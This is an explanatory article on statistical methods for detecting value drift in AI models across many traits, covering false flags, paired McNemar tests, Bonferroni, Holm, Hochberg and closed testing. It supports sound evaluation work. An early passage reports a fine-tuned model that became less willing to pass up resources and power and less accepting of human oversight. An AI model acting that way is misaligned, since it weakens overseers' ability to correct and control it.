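# Multiple-comparison control when testing AI models for drift on many value dimensions

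## Why testing many values at once produces false signs of drift

Evaluators who test many of an AI language model's values to see whether an update has changed them face the multiple comparisons problem, which arises whenever a study runs many tests on the same data. Each test has a small risk of a false alarm, and these risks accumulate, so a study with enough tests will very probably report an effect that does not exist. John Tukey and Henry Scheffé drew statisticians' attention to the problem in the 1950s, and it later became pressing in genetics, once a single experiment could measure tens of thousands of genes.

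Developers and businesses routinely make such updates. A developer may release a new version under an old name, or a business may fine-tune a model by training it further on its own examples. Either change can alter behavior that has little to do with the task that prompted it. To check for this, an evaluator can use a value battery, a set of tests that gives a model a separate score on each of many value dimensions, or traits, such as honesty and acceptance of human oversight. The evaluator runs the battery on the old and new versions, subtracts one set of scores from the other, and asks whether the difference on each trait reflects drift, a real change in the model.

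Averaging all dimensions into a single score avoids running many tests, but it can hide drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a preliminary run on a small open model fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical advice. Across seven dimensions combined, the share of well-aligned answers fell by 2.6 percentage points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, which is no detectable change. But the model's willingness to pass up extra resources and power had dropped by about 18 points, and its acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the second drop was only borderline. To detect changes like these, an evaluator has to test each dimension separately, which means running many tests.

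### From a difference to a flag

Two runs of an unchanged model rarely give the same score, because models generate text partly at random and the automated judges that usually grade the answers make mistakes. When Kaplan sampled the same models twice, the two scores on one trait typically differed by about 3 points. A test for drift must check whether a before-and-after difference is larger than this noise would explain.

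A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the trait did not change. The evaluator estimates the standard error of the shift, which is roughly the size of shift that chance alone tends to produce, and divides the measured shift by it to get z. The evaluator then converts z into a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the trait did not change. A two-sided p-value counts differences in both directions, because a model may become more or less honest. For example, a shift of 4 points with a standard error of 2 gives z = 2 and a two-sided p-value of 0.0455.

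Before testing, the evaluator sets a significance level, conventionally 0.05, which corresponds to a z of 1.96. If the p-value for a trait falls below this level, the evaluator flags the trait as having drifted. A flag on a trait that did not change is called a false flag.

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the trait stayed the same, so it cannot be the probability that the trait did so, though people often read it that way. The share of flags that are false can also differ from the significance level of 0.05. If 16 of 20 tested traits stayed the same and the other four each drifted enough to give their tests an 80% chance of detecting it, the study will produce on average 0.8 false flags (16 × 0.05) and 3.2 correct ones (4 × 0.80), so about one flag in five is false.

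The opposite error is missed drift, a real change that the test doesn't flag. Kaplan quantifies this with the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that a two-sided test at the 5% level would catch 80% of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions per trait, the minimum on the self-interest questions was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer, and between 6.5 and 11 points for models whose answers varied more. On a set of 35 harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so the test could easily miss a sizeable change there.

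With a fixed set of questions, an evaluator who sets a stricter significance level gets fewer false flags but misses more drift, and a looser level does the reverse. Which error matters more depends on what happens after a flag. A false flag may delay a release or lead to a week of pointless investigation, while missed drift may lead to the release of an unsafe model. Asking more questions reduces noise, so the evaluator can lower both error rates, but halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

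### Twenty tests of an unchanged model

Suppose an update changed nothing, and the evaluator tests 20 traits at the 0.05 level. Each test has a 5% chance of raising a false flag, so over many such updates the evaluator would see an average of 20 × 0.05 = 1 false flag per update.

A single test has a 0.95 probability of raising no false flag. If the traits are independent, meaning that the noise in one score has no bearing on the noise in another, the probability that all 20 tests raise no false flag is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore 1 − 0.36, or 64%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. The chance of at least one is 23% with five traits, 92% with 50, and 99.4% with 100.

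The 64% chance of at least one false flag assumes that the traits vary independently. If several traits tend to rise and fall together, false flags cluster, so more studies have none, but the expected number per study is still one.

Kaplan's "null test" shows this effect in practice. Each of 40 model configurations answered all the questions twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers as though they came from different models. The true difference was zero, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons on self-interest, 1 of 40 on oversight, and none of the 40 on harmful requests. A 5% error rate would give six false signs of drift in 120 comparisons on average, and chance can easily explain why there were only three. Kaplan rightly takes the result as evidence that the instrument works, since a sound test at this level should produce about this many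 false positives. But an evaluator who did not know that the models were unchanged could have reported two cases of drift in self-interest.

The number of tests in this calculation is the size of the test family, the set of tests over which a study controls an error rate. It is easy to undercount, because it includes comparisons that a study runs but doesn't report, which could also have produced false positives. For example, *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, ranks nine models and highlights only the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, but it corrects for all 36 possible pairs. Likewise, an evaluator who tests 20 traits and writes about only the three that moved still has a family of 20 tests.

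Families of tests also grow quickly when there are more than two versions to compare. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) counts K(K − 1)/2 pairs for K models, and cites earlier work in which uncorrected pairwise tests produced unstable rankings. Four versions of one model make six pairs, so comparing them on 20 traits takes 120 tests. Statisticians disagree about which tests belong in the same family, but researchers can at least state their choice. *More Than Just Style* (2026), on personality in language models, states the size of every family it corrects over, so readers can repeat the calculations.

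### Two things an evaluator might want to limit

One aim is to make any false flag unlikely. The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false flag in the family of tests. For the 20 unchanged traits, it was 64%. A procedure that controls the FWER at 5% keeps it at or below that level.

An evaluator might instead accept a few false flags as long as most flags are right. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of flags in one study that are false, counted as zero if there are no flags. Evaluators can't compute it for a real study because they don't know which flags are false. A procedure can control the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the average FDP over imagined repetitions of the study. If V is the number of false flags and R is the number of all flags, the FWER is the probability that V ≥ 1, and the FDR is the average of V/R.

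A study with ten flags, one of them false, fails the first standard outright, but its false discovery proportion under the second is 0.1, which many evaluators would accept.

### What drift studies measure in practice

Published studies vary a good deal in how much of this they take on. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They took 550 questions from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries, 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At intervals during training, they saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and had it answer every question five times. Another model, GPT-4o, then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. The study defines a model's value on a topic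 as the averages of these three probabilities over that topic, which add up to one.

It measures change in two ways. Drift magnitude is the difference in one of the three probabilities between two checkpoints, in practice the start and end of a training phase. Drift time is the fraction of training steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest point it reaches. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 with a drift time of 0.09, meaning the shift was essentially complete within the first tenth of training.

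Bhatia and colleagues draw 95% intervals around their curves, but they run no significance tests, give no p-values and make no correction for the number of comparisons. This hardly matters for their largest effects. One training method, fed deliberately one-sided data, raised the same model's support for abortion by 0.84, too large a change to be plausibly due to chance with 50 questions. The small effects are harder to interpret. One table for that model lists 198 drift magnitudes (11 topics, three stances, three training methods, two versions of the data), and many of them are within 0.05 of zero. If each had been tested separately at the 0.05 significance level, about ten would have appeared significant even if nothing had changed.

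Drift time has a related weakness. Every noisy curve has a highest point, so the measure produces a drift time even when there may have been no drift. In the same table, the neutral stance on abortion has a drift time of 0.79 under a method that moved it by 0.00 from start to finish.

Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) used a stricter design to study a different kind of change. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, they scored 12 traits in four models before and after the models played competitive games with one another, with no update in between. This required 48 tests, so they divided 0.05 by 48 to get a significance level of about 0.001. In the games where all players had the same instructions, 31 of the 40 comparisons on pro-social and anti-social traits were still significant. At that level, 40 tests of unchanged traits would produce 0.04 false flags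 on average, so running many tests cannot explain the result if the individual p-values are sound.

### An invented battery of 20 traits

Most real batteries will fall between these cases, with a few strong signals and many doubtful ones. The example below uses invented figures to show this pattern. It has 20 traits in five domains, measured before and after one update. Every shift has a standard error of 2 percentage points, and z is the absolute shift divided by 2.

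| Domain | Trait | Size of shift (points) | z | Two-sided p-value | Flag at 0.05, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | H1 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 0.00047 | yes |
| | H2 | 5.1 | 2.55 | 0.0108 | yes |
| | H3 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0.0278 | yes |
| | H4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.3681 | no |
| Harm avoidance | A1 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 0.0019 | yes |
| | A2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4237 | no |
| | A3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6171 | no |
| | A4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8415 | no |
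| Oversight | O1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.0027 | yes |
| | O2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.0124 | yes |
| | O3 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.1615 | no |
| | O4 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4839 | no |
| Fairness | F1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0455 | yes |
| | F2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3173 | no |
| | F3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5485 | no |
| | F4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7642 | no |
| Privacy | P1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.1096 | no |
| | P2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2301 | no |
| | P3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6892 | no |
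| | P4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9203 | no |

Without correction, the evaluator flags seven of the 20 traits and reports drift in four of the five domains. If no trait had changed and the traits were independent, seven or more flags would occur about three times in 100,000, so at least one trait has almost certainly changed.

Any of the seven flags could still be false. If 15 of the traits had not changed, the evaluator should expect 0.75 false flags on average, and the results would not show which flags were false. F1 is the most likely to be false, since its shift of 4.0 points barely exceeds the 3.92 that a flag requires. H3's shift is only half a point larger. A decision to roll back the update because of fairness, or because of a third honesty trait, would rest on evidence that 20 tests of an unchanged model produce quite often.

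## Getting a valid p-value for each trait

Corrections for multiple comparisons usually start from each test's p-value, and they work only if those p-values are valid. A p-value is valid if, for an unchanged trait, it falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, below 0.01 at most 1% of the time, and so on for any threshold. A correction makes the threshold stricter, but it can't fix p-values that were calculated from a wrong estimate of the noise.

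Suppose an evaluator tests 20 unchanged, independent traits and wants at most a 5% chance of any false flag. One simple correction divides 0.05 by 20, which gives a p-value threshold of 0.0025, or a z of 3.02. If the noise is really 1.5 times as large as the evaluator's estimate, each unchanged trait will cross that threshold 4.4% of the time instead of 0.25%. The chance of at least one false flag is then 59%, close to the 64% expected with valid p-values and no correction. Overestimating the noise reduces false flags but makes the evaluator miss more real drift.

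### Comparing two versions question by question

Both versions of a model normally answer the same questions, and they tend to get the same ones wrong. An evaluator who treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions will therefore overestimate the noise in their difference. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* that this makes the standard error 2.2 times too large in a typical case, where a model gets about half the questions right and about one result in ten differs between versions.

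They avoid the problem with a variant of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It suits any score with two outcomes, such as an answer that is either aligned or not. The evaluator sorts the questions by how the two versions did on each. In this invented example, a trait has 100 questions:

| | New version aligned | New version not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Old version aligned | d = 69 | b = 11 |
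| Old version not aligned | c = 3 | a = 17 |

The old version gave d + b = 80 aligned answers and the new one gave d + c = 72. The drop is (d + b) − (d + c) = b − c = 8, so it depends only on the 14 questions whose score flipped, not on the 69 that both versions passed or the 17 that both failed.

If the trait did not change, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The number of flips for the worse then follows a binomial distribution with n = b + c tosses and a probability of 1/2. The p-value is the probability of getting b or more:

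p = [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of n. With 11 of 14 flips for the worse, p = (364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 16,384 = 0.029. Ignoring the pairing and comparing 80 out of 100 with 72 out of 100 would have given a p-value of about 0.09.

This version of the test is one-sided because Kübler and colleagues wanted to detect only deterioration. An evaluator who counts a change in either direction as drift should double the p-value, which here gives 0.057. The evaluator has to choose between the two versions before seeing the results, since picking the direction afterwards doubles the rate of false flags.

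The test also measures only the net change. If 50 answers flipped for the worse and 50 for the better, the evaluator would find no drift in the trait, even though the model answered 100 questions differently.

### How many answers flip when nothing has changed

Kübler and colleagues developed their test for compressed models, which store numbers less precisely to run faster. They measured accuracy, not values, on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. Before testing any compressed models, they ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in four ways that should have made no difference: repeating the same command, using different software, using one graphics processor instead of eight, and using an older type of processor.

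Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores flipped anyway. The researchers had switched off random sampling, but computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can occasionally change a word. But the flips were well balanced. In the plain rerun, 163 answers got worse and 168 got better (p = 0.63), and the test flagged none of the four variants.

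The researchers then stored the model's intermediate results, known as its cache, in 8 bits instead of 16. This time 1,241 answers got worse and 1,042 got better, so accuracy fell by 0.79 points, with a p-value of 0.0000169. Without pairing, the standard error would have been about 0.44 points instead of 0.19, and z would have been about 1.8 instead of about 4.2.

The number of flips is a poor guide to whether a model got worse. Another compressed version of the same model had a flip rate of 8.7%, almost as high as the 9.0% with the 8-bit cache, but 1,095 of its answers got worse and 1,106 got better. An earlier proposal would have flagged this version, because it treated a flip rate of 5% or more as a warning sign.

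An evaluator can check a value battery by rerunning the old version, as in Kaplan's null test. The rerun should use the same sampling settings as the real comparison, because random sampling adds far more noise than rounding. At a fairly low sampling temperature of 0.3, about 20% of the 8B model's scores on one benchmark flipped between runs. The rerun can't expose every fault. For example, an automated judge that changes between the two real runs could shift the scores by itself.

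### Combining several benchmarks into one decision

With six benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues also needed a way to decide whether a model had deteriorated at all. They propose three tests of the null hypothesis that no benchmark got worse:

- The pooled test adds up the flips from all benchmarks and treats them as one large set.
- The largest-drop test calculates a z for each benchmark from its flips and takes the highest. It then simulates fair coin tosses for every flip, many times over, to find how often chance alone produces a highest z at least that large.
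- Fisher's method, which the statistician Ronald Fisher devised, adds up the logarithms of the separate p-values and multiplies by −2. If nothing changed and the benchmarks are independent, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark.

In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, the pooled test was best at detecting a small decline on every benchmark, and the largest-drop test was best when only one benchmark declined. Fisher's method fell between them. The pooled and largest-drop tests can give very different results for the same model. For an 8B model compressed to 8-bit weights, the pooled p-value was 0.21 but the largest-drop p-value was 0.014, mainly because 17 answers got worse and only four got better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

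Any of these tests could indicate drift somewhere in a value battery, but a significant result would not show which traits had drifted. The evaluator would still need a valid p-value for each trait.

The researchers flag a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below the significance level α. Each test has a false-flag risk of up to α, so the combined risk is guaranteed only to be at most 3α, or 15% when α is 0.05. In their simulations the actual rate was usually lower, because the tests use the same data and often produce false flags together. To guarantee a rate of at most 5%, an evaluator has to require a p-value below 0.05/3, or about 0.0167, from at least one test.

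This changes one of the paper's main results. When the researchers used the 8-bit cache in the larger Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy fell by 0.29 points. The p-values were 0.0251 for the pooled test, 0.0462 for the largest drop and 0.0757 for Fisher's method. Two of them are below 0.05, so the rule flags the model, and the paper cites this result as proof that the method can detect drops of 0.3 points. None of the three is below 0.0167, so the model would not be flagged at that threshold.

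The study also makes 17 such comparisons, which gives 51 p-values in all. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by 51 would remove the flags on the 70B model with the 8-bit cache and the 8B model with 8-bit weights. The 0.79-point drop in the 8B model would still be flagged by a wide margin.

### What counts as an independent observation

McNemar's test treats every flipped answer as an independent coin toss. That is wrong if a battery includes several wordings of the same scenario, because their answers tend to flip together. Suppose nine answers flip, all for the worse, and they come from three scenarios with three wordings each. Nine independent flips would give a one-sided p-value of 1/512, or about 0.002. If the wordings always flip together, there are only three independent flips, and the p-value is 1/8.

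In simulations from *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, ignoring groups of related questions made the standard error of a model's score too small by a factor of about 1.4, 1.6 or 2.1, depending on the size of the groups and how closely related the questions were. The paper cites earlier work that found factors of up to 3 on real benchmarks. These figures are for a single model's score. In a before-and-after comparison, the factor may be smaller because some of the similarity within a group affects both versions equally and cancels out. But it will remain large if an update changes how a model handles a whole type of scenario, which seems quite likely for values.

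Repeated answers to one question raise the same problem. Bhatia and colleagues had each model answer 50 questions per topic five times, which gives 50 independent observations per topic, not 250. Kübler and colleagues point out that if repetitions counted as new evidence, evaluators could make almost any p-value as small as they liked by running the same questions again.

Instead, they average the repeated answers to get one score per question and subtract the new score from the old. If the model did not change, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. A computer can therefore reverse the signs at random many times and count how often the average drop is at least as large as the observed one. If k of m random patterns give a drop that large, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1). If each scenario has several wordings, an evaluator can average over those too and reverse the sign of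 each scenario's average difference.

The sign-reversal test also works for graded scores, such as a rating from 1 to 5, so an evaluator doesn't have to convert them to pass or fail. Kübler and colleagues compared the 8B model with a heavily compressed version on a benchmark of truthful answers. Sign reversal gave a p-value of 0.00001, the smallest possible with 100,000 random patterns. Converting the same scores to pass or fail gave 0.042, which would not be significant after correcting for 20 traits.

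All these tests compare one particular model with another. This is enough for an evaluator deciding whether to release a specific update, but a researcher who wants to show that a training method causes drift needs to train several models with it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on survey questions and answers, where each answer matched the majority view of one of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied each group's share of the answers and compared five sequences of training methods. A score from 0 to 1 measured which group's views the trained model favored, and 0.5 meant it favored neither.

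The models generally ended up more one-sided than their training data. To check this, the researchers repeated all five sequences on the party questions with two more random seeds, which fix random choices in training such as the order of the examples. The effect appeared with all three seeds, but the scores varied, with a typical standard deviation between 0.012 and 0.076 depending on the model and the sequence.

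At the upper end of that range, two runs with the same method and the same data would typically differ by about 0.11 (0.076 × √2), so a gap of 0.2 between two methods, each run once, could be due to chance. Asking more questions wouldn't help, because it would measure each trained model more precisely without reducing the variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the training on education and religion, so the noise for those two is unknown.

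Three runs are enough to show that the random seed affects the results, but too few for a strict test. If a researcher trains three models with each of two methods and compares the methods by shuffling the labels, there are only 20 ways to divide the six models into two groups of three. The one-sided p-value therefore can't be lower than 1/20, or 0.05, even if every model from one method scores higher than every model from the other.

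### When a trait has too few flips to be flagged

The same limit applies to individual traits. If n answers flip, the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 1/2ⁿ, which occurs when all of them flip for the worse. That minimum is 0.031 for five flips and 0.0039 for eight. Meeting a threshold of 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20 traits, takes at least nine flips, or ten in a two-sided test.

Those numbers assume that every flip goes the same way. If one answer improves, it takes 13 flips to get below 0.0025 in a one-sided test, and if two improve, it takes 16. If a trait has 30 questions and a tenth of the answers flip, the p-value for those three flips can't be lower than 0.125. The trait then can't be flagged even without a correction, so a report that it "showed no significant drift" doesn't mean it was really tested.

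The hypothetical battery of 20 traits avoids this problem. If a tenth of the answers flip, its standard error of 2 points corresponds to about 250 questions per trait, of which about 25 flip.

Adding questions helps only if some of them flip. Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out questions whose score never changes over repeated runs of the old model, which nearly halved one benchmark. In two later comparisons, this missed 11% and 14% of the flips. That is reasonable when measuring accuracy but riskier when testing values, because an update may cause a failure on a question that the old model always answered safely.

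Coarse p-values also push the test's false-flag rate below its significance level. With six flips, the two lowest possible one-sided p-values are 0.016 and 0.109, so a test at the 5% level has a false-flag rate of only 1.6%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated this rate for the exact two-sided test at the 5% level, using 9,595 combinations of sample size and other conditions. The rate averaged 2.0% overall and 0.9% in samples of 10 to 30 pairs.

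They recommend a less cautious alternative, the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the exact result observed from the two-sided p-value. For the trait with 11 flips for the worse and three for the better, this lowers the p-value from 0.057 to 0.035. The mid-p test is not mathematically guaranteed to keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%, but the rate did not exceed 5% in any of the 9,595 cases.

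That record may not hold at the much stricter thresholds needed when testing 20 traits. If nine answers flip and all go the same way, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.0039, but the mid-p value is 0.00195, which would flag the trait at a threshold of 0.0025. When nine answers flip on an unchanged trait, they all go the same way 0.39% of the time, more than the 0.25% allowed. The false-positive rate averaged over all possible numbers of flips could still be acceptable, but Fagerland and colleagues checked only the 5% level. The exact test is safer where a correction depends on very small p-values, and adding questions is a better way to make it less conservative than switching to mid-p.

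### Measuring change in single questions

A stable average can hide large changes in individual answers, and one recent study tried to detect them with the reliable change index, a method from clinical psychology. Therapists use it to judge whether a patient has improved by more than the error in the questionnaire would explain. They divide the change in the patient's score by the standard error of the difference, and call the change reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

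In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) used questions in place of patients. He had two pairs of models (Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and 3) answer 2,000 exam-style questions on physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times, and its score on a question was the share of those answers that were correct. Like Kübler and colleagues, he measured accuracy, not values.

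Llama's average rose by 1.6 points and Qwen's by 2.8. By the index, 79% of questions showed no reliable change for Llama and 72% for Qwen. Llama improved on 11.0% of questions and got worse on 10.3%, while Qwen improved on 15.3% and got worse on 12.7%. Llama got worse on more physics questions than it improved on, as did Qwen in law. If values behave similarly, a trait's average could stay steady even though the model now acts quite differently in some scenarios.

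Cacioli also checked what a single answer per question would have found for Llama. This method flagged 329 questions, but the index did not confirm 83 (25%) of them. The paper describes the 25% as a share of unchanged questions, but it is a share of flagged questions. The method also missed 179 of the 425 questions that the index classed as changed, though this figure is uncertain because the paper's counts for Llama elsewhere add up to 591 changed questions.

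The bigger problem is the index's estimate of noise. Cacioli used one standard error for all the questions in a pair, 0.085 for Llama, so a change of two answers in ten counted as reliable. But many questions were so easy or so hard that the models nearly always gave the same result, which pulled the estimate down. A question that a model gets right half the time is much noisier. Even with no real change, the number of correct answers out of ten on such a question would differ by two or more between the versions about 50% of the time. Cacioli acknowledges that the noise varies between questions and suggests that a statistical model that allows for this would be better.

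He also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many changes chance could produce. Qwen had 254 deteriorations, fewer than the 299 needed to reach the top 5% of the shuffled results, so the result did not pass this check. Even a pass would prove little if he swapped the labels separately for each question. A swap turns an improvement into a deterioration of the same size, so the noise in each question stays in the comparison.

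The study makes 2,000 tests per pair of models without any correction, which would produce about 100 false flags per pair even if every p-value were valid. A correction would be hard to apply with only ten answers per question. Dividing 0.05 by 2,000 gives a threshold of 0.000025. In an exact two-sided test comparing ten answers from each model, the p-value is that low only if one model gets all ten right and the other gets none.

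## Controlling the chance of any false flag

Once each trait has a valid p-value, the evaluator has to choose a threshold. Several methods keep the familywise error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one false flag, at or below a level α, usually 5%. They differ in how much real drift they miss and in what they assume about how the traits vary together.

### Weak and strong control

Suppose an evaluator first tests whether anything changed, for example with the pooled test, and stops if the p-value is above 0.05. Otherwise, the evaluator flags every trait whose own p-value is below 0.05. If the update changed nothing, this procedure produces one or more false flags at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call this weak control of the FWER, because the limit holds only when every null hypothesis is true.

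Suppose one of 20 traits drifted by a huge amount. The first test will nearly always be significant, and each of the 19 unchanged traits is then tested without correction. If the traits are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Strong control means that the FWER stays at or below 5% no matter which traits changed or how many. Most updates probably change something, so an evaluator who wants to name the traits that drifted needs strong control.

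Weak control is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a model changed. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) looks for unannounced changes in models that companies offer over the internet. The researchers compare features of two samples of a model's writing, such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary. In one of their methods, they divide the significance level by the number of features and conclude that the model changed if any feature passes. If the model really is different, it doesn't matter for this purpose whether one of those features passed by chance.

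### Dividing the error rate among the traits

Dima and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which flags a trait if its p-value is at most α/m, where m is the number of tests. The proof that this keeps the chance of any false flag at or below α needs only the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities.

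Let m₀ be the number of unchanged traits. Each has a probability of at most α/m of getting a p-value that low, so

FWER ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α.

The calculation uses only the traits that did not change, so the limit holds no matter which traits did, which means the correction gives strong control. The union bound also holds for dependent events, so the traits don't have to be independent.

For the invented battery of 20 traits, the threshold is 0.0025, which flags H1 (p = 0.00047) and A1 (0.0019) but not O1 (0.0027). If all 20 traits were unchanged and independent, the FWER would be 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or 4.9%, so the correction is barely stricter than necessary. It can be much too strict if the traits are correlated, and a permutation method by Peter Westfall and Stanley Young removes some of that excess strictness.

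The evaluator can also divide the 5% unequally, as long as the shares total at most 5% and the evaluator sets them before seeing the results. For example, the four oversight traits could get 0.005 each, leaving 0.03 for the other 16, or 0.001875 each. O1 would then pass and A1 would narrowly fail.

### Holm's step-down method

Bonferroni's threshold allows for the possibility that all m traits are unchanged. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that the threshold can safely rise after each flag. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on. At the first p-value above its threshold, the evaluator stops and leaves that trait and all the remaining ones unflagged. In the battery, this happens at the fourth step:

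| Step | Trait | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H1 | 0.00047 | 0.05/20 = 0.00250 | flag |
| 2 | A1 | 0.0019 | 0.05/19 = 0.00263 | flag |
| 3 | O1 | 0.0027 | 0.05/18 = 0.00278 | flag |
| 4 | H2 | 0.0108 | 0.05/17 = 0.00294 | stop |

Holm's proof shows that the chance of any false flag, early or late, is at most 5%. Suppose 16 of the 20 traits are unchanged. By the union bound, there is at least a 95% chance that all 16 of their p-values are above 0.05/16. In that case, the first unchanged trait the evaluator reaches has at most four traits before it, because only four changed, so its threshold is at most 0.05/16. Its p-value is above that, so the evaluator stops without a false flag. The same argument works for any number of unchanged traits and any dependence between them.

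Holm's method flags everything that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, under the same assumptions. The gain is largest when several traits have changed a lot. In Holm's example of ten independent one-sided tests, four null hypotheses are true, four are false by six standard errors, and two are false by three standard errors. Bonferroni detects both of the smaller effects 43.9% of the time, and Holm's method detects both 56.5% of the time. But Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, found that Bonferroni was still the correction most widely recommended in public health research.

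Bonferroni still has the advantage of matching confidence intervals. Holm points out that his method can't produce narrower intervals than Bonferroni's. For O1, the Bonferroni interval is 6.0 ± 6.05 points, which just includes zero even though Holm's method flags the trait. An evaluator who reports both should explain the mismatch.

A two-sided flag also doesn't strictly establish whether a trait got better or worse. Holm's solution is to test two one-sided hypotheses for each trait, which makes 40 in the battery. H1 and A1 still pass, but O1's one-sided p-value of 0.00135 is just above the threshold of 0.05/38 = 0.00132. The evidence is therefore strong enough to flag a change in O1, but not to establish its direction by this method.

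### Hochberg's step-up method

*A Sharper Bonferroni Procedure for Multiple Tests of Significance* (Hochberg, 1988) presents a method that uses Holm's thresholds but starts with the largest p-value. The evaluator compares the largest p-value with α, the second largest with α/2, the third largest with α/3, and so on, stopping at the first one that is at or below its threshold. The evaluator then flags the trait with that p-value and every trait with a smaller one.

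Hochberg's method always flags at least as many traits as Holm's. For two traits with p-values of 0.040 and 0.045, Holm's method compares 0.040 with 0.025 and flags neither, while Hochberg's compares 0.045 with 0.05 and flags both. Applying Hochberg's method to the battery, the evaluator works down from P4 (0.9203), finds no p-value below its threshold until O1, and so again flags H1, A1 and O1.

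The gain requires an extra assumption about how the p-values depend on each other, because Hochberg's proof relies on R. J. Simes's test of whether every null hypothesis in a set is true. The test rejects the set if, for at least one k from 1 to m, the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/m. Simes proved that the test has an error rate of α when the p-values are independent, and later work extended the result to some forms of positive dependence.

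Under other forms of dependence, Hochberg's method can raise a false flag more than 5% of the time. With two unchanged traits, it does so if either p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05. In the worst case, the two p-values are never both below 0.025, but whenever one falls between 0.025 and 0.05, the other does too. The chance of a false flag is then 0.025 + 0.025 + 0.025 = 7.5%. Real traits are unlikely to behave like this, but Hochberg's method gains nothing in the battery, so there is little reason to take the risk.

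### Adjusted p-values

Instead of changing the threshold, an evaluator can change the p-values and compare them all with the same α. An adjusted p-value is the smallest error level at which a given method would flag the trait. If p₍ⱼ₎ is the jth smallest of m p-values, the three methods adjust the ith smallest as follows, with a maximum of 1:

- Bonferroni: m × p₍ᵢ₎
- Holm: the largest value of (m − j + 1) × p₍ⱼ₎ for j from 1 to i
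- Hochberg: the smallest value of (m − j + 1) × p₍ⱼ₎ for j from i to m

These are the results for the eight lowest p-values in the battery, calculated from the rounded figures:

| Trait | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.00047 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| A1 | 0.0019 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| O1 | 0.0027 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| H2 | 0.0108 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
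| O2 | 0.0124 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| H3 | 0.0278 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| F1 | 0.0455 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| P1 | 0.1096 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |

Adjusted p-values let readers see how close each result was to the threshold. O1 is flagged under Holm's method with an adjusted p-value of 0.049, but adding one unchanged trait to the battery would raise that to 0.051 and remove the flag.

### Closed testing

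Holm's and Hochberg's methods both follow from a more general one called closed testing, which Ruth Marcus, Eric Peritz and K. R. Gabriel published in 1976. For every possible set of traits, including each trait on its own, the evaluator tests the null hypothesis that nothing in the set changed. Twenty traits form 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 such sets. The evaluator runs each test at level α, without correcting for the number of sets, and flags a trait only if the null hypothesis is rejected for every set that contains it.

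This gives strong control because one of the sets consists of exactly the traits that did not change. Its null hypothesis is true, so a valid test rejects it at most 5% of the time. Every unchanged trait belongs to this set, so a false flag on any of them requires rejecting the set's null hypothesis. The chance of any false flag is therefore at most 5%, even though the evaluator ran a million uncorrected tests.

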